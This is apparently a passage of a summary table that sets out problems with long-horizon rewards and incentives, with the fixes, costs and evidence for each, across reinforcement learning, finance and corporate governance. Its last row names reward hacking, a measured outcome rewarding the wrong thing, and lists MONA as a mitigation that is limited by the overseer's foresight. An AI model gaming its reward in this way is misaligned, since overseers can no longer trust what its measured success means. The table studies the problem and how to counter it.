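| Near and distant rewards need different training | TD(Δ) | Can favour the near future | Mixed, with large losses where rewards are rare |
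| Values grow without limit | Fixed horizons | Many estimates; ignores later rewards | Proofs and small experiments |
| Different states look alike | Memory, or training on outcomes | More to learn; noisier targets | Strong in theory, moderate in practice |
| Maximum of noisy estimates is too high | Second estimator | Can undervalue the best action | Strong on Atari games |
| Bidders have no reason to bid full value | Duplicate bidders | More sub-agents to train | One small environment |
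| Values have lost touch with outcomes | Occasional true outcomes, or selection by results | Waiting; little information per result | Clear in theory; mostly analogy for selection |
| Final outcome comes too late | Surrogate index | Fails if effects bypass the early measures | One good field test |
| Long bets tie up money | Interest on stakes | Exchange must invest safely | Clear in theory, few direct data |
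| Investors resell too quickly | Trading taxes or extra votes | Less trading; stronger control by large owners | Mostly disappointing |
| Managers favour quick results | Pay tied to long-term results | Managers bear more risk | One good comparison of close votes |
| Measured outcome rewards the wrong thing | MONA | Limited by the overseer's foresight | Three small tests |
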